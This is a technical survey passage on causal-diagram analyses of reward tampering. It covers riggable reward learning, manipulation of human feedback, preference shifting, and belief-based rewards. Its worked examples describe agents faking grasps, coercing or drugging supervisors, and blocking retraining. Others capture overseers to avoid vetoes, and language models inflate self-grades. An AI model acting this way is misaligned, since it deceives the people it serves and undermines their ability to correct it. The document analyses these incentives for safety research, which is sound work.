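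An unriggable process can also leave the agent with an active motive to interfere. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent that will play white or black depending on a coin flip and earn reward if its side wins. Before the flip, it can reverse its reward so that it earns reward if its opponent wins. Whether or not it does this, it has a 1/2 chance of being rewarded for a win by white, so the process is unriggable. The agent still has reason to reverse the reward, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

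Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has the same expected reward functions as some uninfluenceable process, if the set of possible environments is large enough. The equivalent process may make little sense as an account of anyone's preferences. In the example where the parents answer independently, one such process uses 1.5 times the banker function minus 0.5 times the doctor function when both parents would say "banker".

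### What riggable agents do

A riggable process can lead an agent to make a choice that is worse under every reward function it might learn. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", and asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever career is right. The agent still asks the mother, because it then receives 10 − 1 = 9 instead of the 1 it would receive by asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes such a choice.

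Armstrong and colleagues also tested the example in a gridworld, using Q-learning. Money gives a reward of 10 under the banker function, a stethoscope gives 1 under the doctor function, and every move subtracts 0.1. The father is closer than the mother, and an agent that asks neither parent keeps an equal mixture of both functions. They compared this agent with one that used whatever the mother would have said, which they took to be the correct answer.

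| What the parents would say | What the riggable or influenceable agent does | Its own estimate of its reward | Reward under the correct function |
|---|---|---|---|
| mother "banker", father "doctor" | asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| both "doctor" | asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| independent answers | asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 |

The comparison agent earned 9.9, 0.9 and 5.0 in the same three cases. In the first case, the riggable agent already knows what the mother will say but must hear it before it can count the full reward for banking. In the second, it avoids asking a question because it knows the answer would lower its reward, much as the agent with the wrong weights walks around the user.

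The comparison agent uses a *counterfactual* method, taking the reward function that the learning process would have produced if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an agent told to maximize the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour. That agent can write the reward itself. It would gain nothing by forging a note if the instruction referred instead to what someone would have written had nobody turned the agent on.

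The 2019 paper represents this with two copies of the feedback node, D_t for the answers the agent actually receives and D̃_t for the answers it would have received under a safe policy. Only D̃_t has an arrow to the reward. If the safe policy never goes near the fool, a simple reward model can trust these answers, because the agent's real visits don't affect them. But the designer has to choose a suitable safe policy. In the gridworld, the mother's answer counted as correct only because the safe policy was to ask her.

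Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process therefore have to settle much of it in advance, which makes later correction harder.

A reader commenting on *Learning and manipulating learning* points out that an agent may still have reason to manipulate people even when it can't influence its reward function. If that function rewards the teacher's smiles, the agent could inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling. The teacher is part of the state, so the manipulation follows the path A → S → R and doesn't involve the feedback node.

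## The human as a node: perception, judgement and preferences

A diagram in which the smiling teacher is only part of the state doesn't show what the drug does to the teacher, or how drugging people differs from lying to them or threatening them. The modeler has to give the person separate nodes to represent those differences.

### Three graphs from 2018

Everitt and Hutter drew three graphs with different roles for the human. In the first, a programmer writes the reward function before launch and never corrects it. In the second, a human gives each reward directly, without a reward function, for example by pressing thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In the third, the human supplies feedback data to a *reward predictor*, a program that keeps learning what deserves reward and scores the agent's observations.

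The second and third graphs add two nodes. Oᴴ_t is what the human perceives at time t, and H_t is the human who turns that perception into a reward or an answer. The agent can't observe either directly.

| Who or what produces the reward | Nodes between the state and the reward | Nodes the action should not influence directly |
|---|---|---|
| a preprogrammed reward function | the agent's observation, the reward function | both of these, and the reward signal |
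| a human | Oᴴ_t, H_t | both of these, and the reward signal |
| a reward predictor that a human trains | Oᴴ_t, H_t, the feedback data, the agent's observation, the reward predictor | all five, and the reward signal |

When a human gives the reward directly, the agent gains nothing by falsifying its own observation, because the human judges by what they see themselves. The designers also have no reward program to get wrong. But the agent can now falsify what the human sees, and the human may give the wrong reward. And the designers can't give the agent a copy of the human for scoring its plans, as they could with a reward program.

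The third graph again includes a program that the agent can use for scoring, but now the human can correct it. If the agent fills its own camera's view with fake diamonds, the human can look at the real board and report that things are going badly. The program then learns to give that view a low score, and the agent has to do something useful or find another trick. This protection lasts only as long as the human controls the feedback. Everitt and Hutter imagine an AI that runs a city according to preferences that residents submit online. It discovers that it can submit any number of preferences itself, and soon uses them to approve everything it does.

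### Deceiving, coercing and altering a person

Everitt and Hutter's examples include three different ways to get undeserved approval from a person. In a real case of deception, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object placed its hand so that it only appeared to a human evaluator to be holding it. In an imagined case of coercion, a household robot takes its owner's vinyl records hostage and breaks one whenever the owner gives less than the maximum reward. In an imagined case of altering a person, an agent invents a drug that makes people happy and likely to approve of anything, and gives its supervisor an unlimited supply.

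| What the agent does | Does the person see the situation correctly? | Are the person's standards the same as before? | Does the reward match the person's opinion of the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| poses its hand near the object | no | yes | yes |
| threatens the records | yes | yes | no |
| supplies the drug | possibly | no | yes |

Only the drug clearly needs one of the unwanted arrows, A_t → H_t. The posed hand is really where it appears to be, and the threat to the records is real, so both can earn reward by the path the designers wanted, which runs from the action through the state, what the person sees, and the person to the reward. Everitt and Hutter find the hand and threat cases by separately asking whether each node could be misleading even if nobody has interfered with it. An agent that hacks the person's news feed to insert stories about its good works does use an unwanted arrow,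 to Oᴴ_t.

A modeler can show coercion in the diagram by splitting H_t into two nodes, one for the person's opinion of the work and one for the reward they give. The posed hand then affects the reward through the person's opinion, while the threat affects it by a path that bypasses the opinion.

The human's preferences are also a node in these graphs, and no arrow leads into it. A supervisor on the drug gives different rewards but, by assumption, still wants the same things as before. The 2021 paper makes the same assumption about Θᴿ_*. The assumption makes it easy to classify the drug as tampering, but it also rules out an agent changing what someone really wants.

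### Preferences that the agent can change

To allow for that possibility, the modeler gives the intended reward parameter a time index and lets it depend on the agent's action:

P(Θᴿ_{*,t+1} | Θᴿ_{*,t}, S_t, A_t)

The user's preferences at the next step now depend on their current preferences, the state of the board and the agent's action, such as making an argument. The reward function in force then follows these new preferences, through an arrow from Θᴿ_{*,t+1} to Θᴿ_{t+1}. The modeler could omit the new node, since the action already has an arrow to Θᴿ_{t+1}, but the diagram would then not distinguish talking the user into liking rocks from stepping on the tile that flips the weight for rocks.

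Applying the path test to the 2021 diagrams with this change gives the following results.

| Agent | Path from the first action through the user's preferences to a reward | Possible motive |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | A₁ → Θᴿ_{*,2} → Θᴿ₂ → R₂ | to make the user easier to satisfy |
| Current-reward-function, considering time-inconsistency | A₁ → Θᴿ_{*,2} → Θᴿ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃¹ | to prevent a correction |
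| Current-reward-function, ignoring time-inconsistency | none | none |
| Direct learning | A₁ → Θᴿ_{*,2} → R₂ | to make the user easier to satisfy |
| Counterfactual | none | none |

The agent that considers time-inconsistency already had a reason to avoid the user, and now it also has a reason to persuade them. On the earlier board, the initial weights wrongly favor rocks. Suppose the user can correct the weights by radio, so the agent can't avoid the correction by walking around them. If the agent does nothing, its total by the initial weights is 1 + 0 = 1, the same as after a visit to the user. If it first convinces the user that rocks are good and diamonds are bad, the user leaves the weights alone and the total is 1 + 1 = 2.

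Allowing preferences to change reverses the conclusion about direct learning. With fixed preferences, a direct-learning agent could have an incentive to influence the user's feedback only by making it more informative. If preferences can change, there is also a path to reward that passes through neither the feedback nor the agent's later actions.

In the example with one rock and one diamond, each equally likely to be good or bad, the agent gets an expected reward of 1 if it asks the expert. It gets 2 if it instead persuades the user to value both objects and carries both in, but that result is worth 0 on average by the user's original preferences.

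A direct-learning agent had no reason to ask the fool, whose answers were uninformative. Persuasion, however, changes what the user wants, so the agent can correctly conclude that both objects are now good. The proof that an agent can't steer its own beliefs assumed that Θᴿ_* has the same probabilities under every policy. That assumption fails here, because the probability that the user ends up liking both objects is 1/4 if the agent asks the expert and 1 if it persuades the user.

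Persuasion can be worthwhile for the agent even when it is unreliable. If it works with probability p and otherwise leaves the user's preferences unchanged, the agent expects 2p from trying it and then carrying both objects in, so it prefers persuasion to asking the expert whenever p is greater than 1/2.

The conclusions about the other two agents still hold, with qualifications. An agent that ignores time-inconsistency has no motive to change the user's preferences as long as those preferences affect only the reward function. Everitt and colleagues make a similar assumption about the implemented reward function, which they call *private* if it can't directly affect the state. That assumption may be reasonable for weights in a program, but people act on their preferences. A user who has come to like rocks may carry some into the goal area, so an agent that is rewarded for rocks would have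 a reason to make the user like them.

The counterfactual agent still has nothing to gain from persuading the user, because its reward depends only on the preferences the user would have had under the safe policy. But the designers now need a model of how a person's preferences develop, including under influences that nobody wants to test on people. They also need a policy that is safe for someone who can be influenced, which is harder to find than one that only asks the right person.

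### Keeping influence out of the reward

Some of this influence is hard to avoid, because people have to see what a system did before they can judge it. Ward, Everitt and colleagues' *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective* represents human preferences as a node between the system's behavior and the feedback. The post considers adding a second AI system to warn the person about errors and attempts at manipulation. This may make manipulation harder, but the path through the person's preferences remains, and the first system gains an incentive to deceive the second.

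Another option, which *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) suggests, is to have one person talk to the system and another evaluate it. The preferences of the person in the conversation then no longer affect the reward. But the evaluator still has to learn what happened, so a path remains from the system's words to the reward through the evaluator's judgement. Training a new agent on each round of feedback instead breaks the link between rounds, because an agent that influenced someone won't receive that person's later rewards.

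Ward and colleagues also compare two ways to change the objective. An *impact measure* penalizes the agent if the user's preferences differ from what they would have been without it. In the example with one rock and one diamond, persuasion changes one of the user's two opinions on average, so a penalty of more than 1 per changed opinion removes the incentive to persuade. But the penalty also gives the agent an incentive to stop the user from developing new interests. A *path-specific objective* calculates the reward as if the agent's action had no effect on the user's preferences. Persuading the user and carrying in both objects is then worth 0 on average, and the agent has no incentive to change the user's mind or to prevent it from changing.

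### Whose preferences should score each step

Once preferences can change, the designers have to decide which ones count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this choice with a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*. Its reward parameter θ represents everything in a person's mind that affects how they evaluate an action, including beliefs, moods and preferences. The state and θ change together, and the system's actions can affect both.

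In the main example, Bob initially doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. At each step, the system can show him some or do nothing. Bob gives the first exposure a score of −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who gives each further exposure a score of +100. The original Bob gives doing nothing a score of 10 per step. If each step is scored by Bob's preferences at that time, two steps of exposure earn −100 + 100 = 0, compared with 20 for doing nothing. Over three steps, exposure earns 100 and doing nothing earns 30, so the system does best by converting him.

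A second example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, describes a man who dreams of being a poet but would hate the life. Carroll and colleagues work out what an optimal system would do in both cases under each of eight objectives.

| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Bob, who starts out disliking conspiracy theories | The would-be poet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | those the person has at that step | converts him | leaves him alone |
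| Final | those the person has at the end | converts him | encourages him until the last step |
| Initial | those the person had at the start | leaves him alone | encourages him |
| Natural shifts | those the person would have had without the system | leaves him alone | encourages him |
| Constrained real-time | those the person has at that step, with any influence on them forbidden | leaves him alone | leaves him alone |
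| Myopic | those the person has now, looking one step ahead | leaves him alone | encourages him |
| Privileged | one set that the designers choose | depends on the choice | depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | all of them, and none may do worse than without the system | leaves him alone | leaves him alone |

Carroll and colleagues classify the current-reward-function agent under the initial objective. This agent serves Bob well if he still holds his original views when it first learns his preferences. If he is already a conspiracy theorist by then, it keeps him one, and draws him back to those beliefs if he loses interest. They call this *reward lock-in*. Asking him again later might not help, because by then he would say he wants more of the same.

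Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition of an incentive, which is why the poet's case seems to conflict with the finding that an agent that ignores time-inconsistency has no motive to change the user's preferences. Under their definition, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes a person's preferences develop differently than they would have without the system, even if the change is a side effect. The system encourages the man because his present self wants to be a poet. His later misery plays no part in the plan, so the path test correctly finds no motive to cause it.

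Carroll and colleagues find none of the eight objectives satisfactory. Some reward undesirable influence, and others are so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy. Carroll and colleagues don't think designers should try to remove all influence, since tutoring and therapy help people by changing them. ParetoUD was their attempt to allow beneficial influence, provided every version of the person agrees that it does no harm. In Bob's case, the two versions disagree so strongly that ParetoUD allows only inaction.

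### Which influence is legitimate

Carroll and colleagues argue that the mathematical structure of a case may not be enough to settle whether influence is legitimate. In one of their examples, a digital personal trainer can nudge Diana to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she has exercised she is glad of it and wants more. Her case has the same states, actions, transitions and rewards as Bob's. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of converting Bob, but a rule based only on structure has to treat the two cases alike.

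Moving θ into the state doesn't settle which preferences to use when scoring each step. Carroll and colleagues consider two ways to read the resulting model. If each reward depends on the preferences in the current state, the modeler has chosen the real-time objective, which leads to Bob's conversion. Otherwise, the modeler still has to decide which preferences to use.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that a system should follow legitimate changes in a person's moral preferences but perhaps ignore others, and that telling them apart requires knowing how each change came about. Someone's answers may drift because they have stopped weighing all the information in front of them, or because they are still working out what they think. A node that records only the preferences at each step does not show which of these caused the drift.

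A modeler could add the mechanism to the diagram as two paths from the system's action, one through what the person perceives and how they think it over, and one that bypasses their thinking. Ward and colleagues define manipulation as intentional and covert influence, but a discussion below their post shows how hard it is to decide which path an influence takes. One reader objects that "covert" has no objective meaning, because almost anything could appeal to somebody's biases. The reader proposes treating a person as having a boundary, like a cell membrane, and counting influence as manipulation if it breaks through the boundary instead of entering by a channel the person controls. The reply is that honest and manipulative arguments both enter through the eyes and ears. The modeler would still have to decide which of them broke through the boundary.

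*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that interaction partly creates preferences instead of merely revealing them, which raises a problem for any objective that relies on a person's original preferences. If so, earlier systems may already have influenced the preferences that a designer records at the first step, and there is no obvious reason to give those preferences special authority. The paper also argues that a system can satisfy people's expressed preferences whether it respects their agency or shapes what they want, so preference satisfaction can't be used to tell the two apart. The direct-learning agent that talks the user into liking both objects is a small example of a system that shapes what people want.

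### The human as a second decision-maker

The calculation for Bob adds a score from one version of him to a score from another. If Bob knew how the system would use these scores, he would have a reason to exaggerate. His original self could report −1,000 instead of −100 to prevent the conversion, and the conspiracy theorist could respond with an even larger number. Carroll and colleagues note that this escalation has no natural end. If Bob chooses his answers with their consequences in mind, the modeler has to draw him as a second decision-maker with his own utility node, rather than as a chance node with a fixed table of responses.

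*Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) makes the same change to a diagram of military deterrence. The potential aggressor first appears as a chance node that responds to the other side's messages, and then as a player who chooses a response. Strategic considerations arise only in the second version.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. A robot receives a reward of 1 whenever its supervisor approves a grasp. A real grasp takes effort that lowers the robot's utility by 0.4, while a pose that only looks like a grasp takes no effort. The supervisor can approve on sight or first look from a second angle, which exposes any fake but lowers the supervisor's utility by 0.2. The supervisor gains 1 by approving a real grasp, loses 1 by approving a fake, and gains 0 by rejecting a fake.

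If the supervisor is a chance node that takes a second look 10 percent of the time, the robot expects 0.9 from a fake and 0.6 from a real grasp, so it always fakes. A supervisor who makes decisions would respond to constant faking by always taking a second look, and the robot would then do better to grasp the object. But if the robot never faked, the second look would waste money. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, the supervisor takes a second look 40 percent of the time, which makes a fake worth 0.6, the same as a real grasp. The robot fakes 20 percent of the time, which makes approving on sight and taking a second look equally good for the supervisor.

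This result depends on the supervisor knowing how often the robot fakes a grasp. A supervisor who thinks only 5 percent of grasps are fake expects 0.9 from approving on sight and 0.75 from looking twice, so they never look twice. The robot can then fake every grasp and earn 1 each time, more than it could earn from the careless supervisor in the chance node. Treating people as strategic can therefore make them look better protected than they are.

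### A path definition of manipulation

With two decision-makers in the diagram, a modeler can define manipulation by paths. Ward (2021), in *Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, says that a manipulator M has a *manipulation incentive* over a target T if the diagram contains two paths:

A_M → A_T → R_M

A_M → R_T

The first path means the manipulator can influence the target's decision and gain reward from it. The second means the manipulator can also influence the target's reward. The robot that takes the records hostage meets both conditions. Its threat changes the owner's choice of reward, which raises the robot's reward, and the broken records lower the owner's reward. A target drawn as a chance node has no reward, so the second condition can't be met, and the modeler can find only an ordinary incentive to control that node.

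Ward is mainly interested in cases where several AI systems learn from different people. For example, two robots might compete for the same diamonds, each learning what to collect from its own user. The first robot could convince the second robot's user to ask for rocks, leaving the diamonds for itself without changing the second robot's program. The causal path runs from the first robot's action through the user's decision and the second robot's decision to the first robot's reward.

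The two conditions also cover many cases that nobody would call manipulation. An employer who offers a worker a bonus influences the worker's decision, gains from it and affects the worker's pay. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) treats incentive as only one of four aspects of manipulation, alongside intent, covertness and harm. It adds that a system may have an incentive and not act on it.

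The definition of deception is narrower and also requires a target that makes decisions. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023), one agent deceives another about a statement if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the statement, and the deceiver doesn't believe it. In the paper's war game, an agent knows whether it is weak or strong, but a potential attacker sees only whether it defends or retreats. A weak agent that defends may lead the attacker to believe that it is strong. The paper infers beliefs from how each agent would adapt its behavior, so the definition can't apply to a target with a fixed table of responses.

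Adding a second decision-maker is still not enough to represent the drug, because the person's utility function remains fixed. The modeler must also add Θᴿ_{*,t} and represent the person as a separate decision-maker at each time step, as with an agent whose reward function can change. Someone who expects to be talked into new preferences may reasonably try to avoid the conversation, just as the current-reward-function agent walks around the user.

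### Oversight and override as variables

Models of shutdown make their assumptions about human rationality explicit. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) restates three conditions from earlier work by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt. *Obedience* means the system shuts down when the human tells it to. *Vigilance* means the human gives that order whenever shutdown has the higher expected value given what they have seen. *Caution* means immediate shutdown is not expected to do harm.

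Vigilance is a demanding condition because the human's expectation must account for how the system actually behaves. If the system always reports that all is well, a vigilant person learns nothing from the report. Anyone who found it reassuring would fail the condition, as would the supervisor who thinks only 5 percent of the grasps are fake. The paper also proves that responsiveness to human intervention is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to benefit people.

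Human attention is limited, so an overseer also has to decide when to use it. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models the human and the AI system as players and examines when the human should step in. Its model does not require the system to be uncertain about what the human wants.

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) considers an agent that regards its goal as settled and doesn't expect oversight to correct its mistakes. For such an agent, the chance of a human override lowers the expected achievement of almost any goal, so a path runs from its actions through the likelihood of an override to its objective. A goal of protecting human welfare would stop the agent from killing its overseers, but not necessarily from making them less willing to intervene.

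Clark's argument depends on the number of overseers. If an agent cares about the total welfare of a population, harming the few people who hold the veto reduces that total only slightly. Under Clark's simplifying assumptions, that harm can deter the agent only if the overseers' share of the population is at least as large as the share of its goal that the agent would recover by capturing them. Suppose 10 people oversee an agent that serves 10,000, and the agent loses 1 percent of its goal to the risk of an override. The overseers are 0.1 percent of the population, so the agent would still gain by capturing them. It would take at least 100 overseers to deter it.

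The incentive can reverse if the agent is uncertain about its goal, because the human's decision then gives it information about what to do. Suppose a plan is worth +1 or −1, and the agent thinks it is good with probability 0.8. Acting without asking is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the agent proposes the plan to a human who judges correctly 90 percent of the time, it expects 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.7, so it prefers to ask. If the human is right only 70 percent of the time, asking is worth 0.5 and the agent prefers to act alone. In this example, the agent defers only to someone whose judgement it considers more reliable than its own. *The Oversight Game* describes other researchers' related finding that private information can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown.

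## The agent's beliefs as nodes

A reward function that takes only a camera image as input will reward an agent for taping a photograph of a diamond over the lens. If the agent has a good model of the world, it knows that the image no longer shows where the real diamond is, because it put the photograph there. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard proposes using this knowledge by computing the agent's utility from its beliefs about the world instead of its observations. Hibbard compares the agent to a dog owner whose dogs are out of sight in the kitchen. The owner judges how happy they are from a mental model of the house, and a film on television doesn't change that model because the owner knows the film is make-believe.

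### Utility from a learned model

The calculation has two steps. The agent first finds the most probable model q of its environment, given its history h of actions and observations. The model has internal states, which the agent has to infer from that history. The agent then averages the utility over every possible sequence z of those states, weighted by how probable the history makes each one:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

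In one of Hibbard's examples, the agent observes a switch in its environment that takes a new random value every fourth step and otherwise stays the same. At each step the agent guesses the switch's next value, and a correct guess is worth 1. The agent can also override its observation of the switch with any value it chooses, which gives it a simple delusion box.

If utility depended on the observation, the agent could make the observation match every guess and earn 1 per step. Hibbard instead makes utility depend on the switch in the agent's model. An agent that keeps watching the switch guesses correctly on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, averaging (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. An agent that always overrides its observation loses track of the switch and averages 0.5, so Hibbard's agent chooses not to use the delusion box.

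This works only if the agent's model distinguishes the switch from the observation of it. The agent can learn the difference by overriding the observation for a step or two. When it stops, the old value comes back, so something other than the observation must have stored it. The agent must also include its own actions in the history, or it could not learn that some of them block its view.

Hibbard offers examples rather than a general proof, and they depend on the environment being partly random. In a deterministic environment, an agent that has learned an accurate model can predict everything without observing it, so it loses nothing by blinding itself. The designers also have to define the utility function before the agent has learned a model, so they can only write a specification, such as "John Smith is healthy", and rely on the agent to find something in its model that fits. If nothing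 fits, the agent fails or keeps looking. The match can change as the agent learns more.

### Belief states in the diagram

To draw this proposal, Everitt and colleagues add two kinds of node. The *predictive model* Θᴾᴹ_k is the model the agent uses at time k to predict what will happen. The *belief state* B_t^k is that model's summary of the evidence up to time t. The reward function takes the belief state as its input:

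R_t^k = R(B_t^k; Θᴿ_k)

A belief state can take many forms, including the internal state of a neural network. Kaelbling et al. (1998) describe the standard one, a list with a probability for each possible state of the world. After taking action a and observing o, the agent updates its old belief b as follows, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new belief in s′ ∝ P(o | s′, a) × Σ_s P(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

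In their example, an agent is in a row of four squares that look alike except that the third contains a goal. It starts with a probability of 1/3 for each of the other squares. It then tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise moves it west (a wall at either end keeps it where it is). If it doesn't see the goal, its probabilities for the four squares, from west to east, become 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After another move east without seeing the goal, they are 0.1, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The agent has learned a good deal about its position from its moves and from not seeing the goal. If it calculates these beliefs correctly, earlier data add no information about its current state, so a single node can replace the whole history.

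Kaelbling et al. also assign rewards to beliefs, by averaging the rewards for the possible states, weighted by the probability the agent gives each state. They acknowledge that this may look strange, because the agent seems to earn reward "for merely believing that it is in good states". They answer that the agent forms its beliefs with a correct model of the world, so the average is the true expected reward. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) uses a similar average when an agent can't be sure which events have occurred. It weights the reward for each possible step in a task by the probability that the agent has just completed that step.

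### The predictive model as a new target

Two predictive models can represent the same belief differently. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one model represents 90 percent confidence that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and another represents it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that receives only these numbers has no information about which state each one refers to. If the model switches from one encoding to the other, the reward function starts rewarding the opposite behavior, even though the environment hasn't changed. Either tampering or ordinary further training could cause such a switch.

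Suppose state 1 means that the diamond is in the goal area, and the reward function returns the first of the two numbers. The agent is 90 percent confident that the diamond is there. The designers are about to retrain its predictive model, and the retraining will swap the order of the numbers. The agent can first allow or block the retraining, and then leave the diamond alone or push it out of the goal area.

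| First move | What the second decision-maker does | Score by the original model and reward function, R₂¹ + R₃¹ |
|---|---|---|
| block the retraining | leaves the diamond alone | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 |
| allow the retraining | pushes the diamond out, which raises the first number from 0.1 to 1 | 0.9 + 0 = 0.9 |
| allow it, and have the reward function read the second number instead | leaves the diamond alone | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 |

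An agent that considers time-inconsistency therefore has a motive worth 0.9 to block the retraining, by this path:

A₁ → Θᴾᴹ₂ → A₂ → B₃¹ → R₃¹

The first move determines which model the second decision-maker uses, and so what it does with the diamond. The original model then produces a belief about the result, and the original reward function scores that belief. The last row shows that the agent doesn't need to keep its old model if the reward function changes along with the model.

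An agent that ignores time-inconsistency plans as if it will choose its second move with its present model. It scores all three options at 1.8, so it has no reason to block or cause the retraining. Everitt and colleagues reach both conclusions by assuming that the reward function stays fixed and that the predictive model is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. But if the designers retrain the model and forget to retrain the reward function, this agent will push the diamond out too. The 2019 version of the paper suggests training the reward function on the agent's internal states as they evolve, so that the two stay matched.

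### What a taped picture is worth

Suppose the predictive model stays as it is, and the agent has one move. The diamond will be in the goal area at the next step with probability 0.1 if the agent leaves it alone and 0.9 if the agent pushes it. The agent can instead tape a picture over the lens, so that the camera shows a diamond in the goal area whether or not one is there.

An agent that accounts for the tape knows that it would see a diamond in either case. Its probability that the diamond is really there, after seeing the picture, is

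(0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.1

| Plan | Expected reward computed from the image | From a belief that accounts for the tape | From a belief that mistakes the picture for a diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| leave everything alone | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| tape the picture over the lens | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| push the diamond | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Taping is the best plan when the reward is computed from the image. If the reward instead depends on a belief that accounts for the tape, taping brings no more reward than doing nothing, so the agent pushes the diamond.

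The result holds for any kind of trick. The direct-learning agent couldn't plan to shift its average belief about the user's preferences, because no action changed those preferences. An agent with a correct model can shift its average belief about the diamond, but only by changing the chance that the diamond is there. Pushing the diamond raises the average belief from 0.1 to 0.9, while taping the lens leaves it at 0.1.

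### The tampering path remains

The 2021 diagrams of belief-based agents have no node for the observation. They draw an arrow from the state directly to the belief, so they contain no path for input tampering. An appendix to the paper combines all the parts of the reward process in one model and gives an equation for each node. For the first decision, the relevant equations have these parents:

| Node | Parents |
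|---|---|
| observation parameter, Θᴼ₂ | S₁, A₁ and the previous parameter, Θᴼ₁ |
| observation, O₂ | S₂, Θᴼ₂ |
| belief state, B₂¹ | B₁¹, A₁, O₂, Θᴾᴹ₁ |
| reward, R₂¹ | B₂¹, Θᴿ₁ |

(The formula for the observation parameter leaves out the previous parameter, but the sentence introducing it includes it, as a lasting piece of tape requires.) The arrows form a complete path from the first action to the reward:

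A₁ → Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → B₂¹ → R₂¹

None of the agent's later actions lie on this path, so by the path test, input tampering may still be an instrumental goal. The simplified diagrams still include the path, but as part of the arrow from S₂ to B₂¹. They have no path through Θᴾᴹ₂, so an agent that ignores time-inconsistency has no motive to alter its predictive model, but it may still have a motive to cover the lens.

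The way the agent forms its belief protects the camera. The action has a second arrow into the belief state, A₁ → B₂¹, because the agent takes its own last move into account when it interprets the image. Taping the lens changes the image, but the agent knows about the tape and so infers something different from it, and with a correct model the two effects cancel. If the modeler deleted A₁ → B₂¹ and the agent read every image as if the lens were clear, its belief would rise to 1 and taping would be the best plan.

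The appendix's equation for the reward parameter includes neither the state nor the action, so on its own it would imply that the agent can't tamper with the reward function. The update distribution in the main text includes both.

### When the belief is wrong

If the agent's model leaves out the effect of tape, it predicts that taping the lens won't change the image, so the agent has no reason to try it. If the agent tapes the lens by accident, it sees a diamond and wrongly concludes that one is there. The risk of deliberate tampering comes afterward, when the agent has to explain why the image changed. It may conclude that the picture hides the goal area or that taping the lens brings a diamond there. If it gives probability q to the wrong explanation, it expects q + 0.1 × (1 − q) from taping the lens again, which exceeds the 0.9 it expects from pushing the diamond when q is greater than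 8/9.

Whether the agent corrects this mistake depends on what it sees later. On the board with fake diamonds, a fifth attempt clears the lens, and the real board comes back into view. An agent that thought it had been making diamonds would then find them gone. Everitt and colleagues argue that training a model to predict future observations therefore favors tracking the real diamonds on this board. If the tape could never come off and no other observation depended on the real diamond, both explanations would predict the same images, and training would not favor the right one.

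The 2019 version also discusses agents whose plans score well in their world model but fail in the real environment. It treats this as a question of where the modeler draws the agent's boundary. If the agent includes both the planner and the world model, it has no motive to deceive itself. If the agent is only the planner, the world model is part of its environment, and the planner may well exploit the model's errors. Everitt and Hutter expect such failures to be relatively benign, since a plan based on a false model usually doesn't accomplish much.

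### When the reward function misreads the belief

An agent with accurate beliefs can still be rewarded for tampering if the reward function misinterprets those beliefs. To predict later images, the agent's belief state has to represent both the picture over the lens and the real diamond's probable location. It might assign probability 0.1 to "a diamond is in the goal area" and 1 to "the camera shows a diamond in the goal area". A reward function that uses the second number gives a reward of 1 for taping the picture over the lens, even though the agent isn't fooled. The 2019 paper warns that there may be no clear boundary in an agent's internal states between its beliefs about the board and its beliefs about its own camera. Everitt and colleagues accordingly conclude in 2021 that belief-based rewards solve input tampering only if the reward function can accurately infer from the belief state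 whether the task is complete.

When an agent is asked what it believes, its answer is another action, not a direct reading of its belief state. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) tested language models that graded their own work. The models gave themselves higher grades when the grades determined their reward, even though the grading procedure was the same in every condition. In a diagram, the grade would be a decision node with an arrow directly to the reward, so the average of the agent's beliefs doesn't constrain the grade.

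A reward function can also create a motive to cover the lens even when it is computed from the right number. Suppose the agent has just pushed the diamond and is 90 percent confident that it went into the goal area. The agent can now look at the area and find out, or tape over the lens and stay at 90 percent.

| How the reward function uses the agent's confidence | Expected reward from looking | Reward from covering the lens |
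|---|---|---|
| pays the probability itself | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| pays 1 if the probability is at least 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| pays 1 if the probability is at least 0.95 | 0.9 | 0 |

With the low threshold, the agent avoids looking because a look could only reduce its reward, while the high threshold gives it a strong reason to keep the lens clear. Everitt and colleagues recommend something like the high threshold, since a reward function that gives reward only when the task is clearly complete encourages the agent to produce evidence. The averages used by Hibbard and by Kaelbling et al. correspond to the first row, where the agent has no motive to look or to avoid looking unless it needs the information for a later move.

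The 2019 version avoids the problem with the low threshold by scoring predicted states instead of predicted beliefs. The agent simulates what will happen and applies the reward function to each simulated board. The diamond is in the goal area in 90 percent of the simulations whether or not the agent covers the lens, so both plans are worth 0.9. According to a footnote, designers could create a motive for belief tampering by having the agent predict its future mental states and scoring those.

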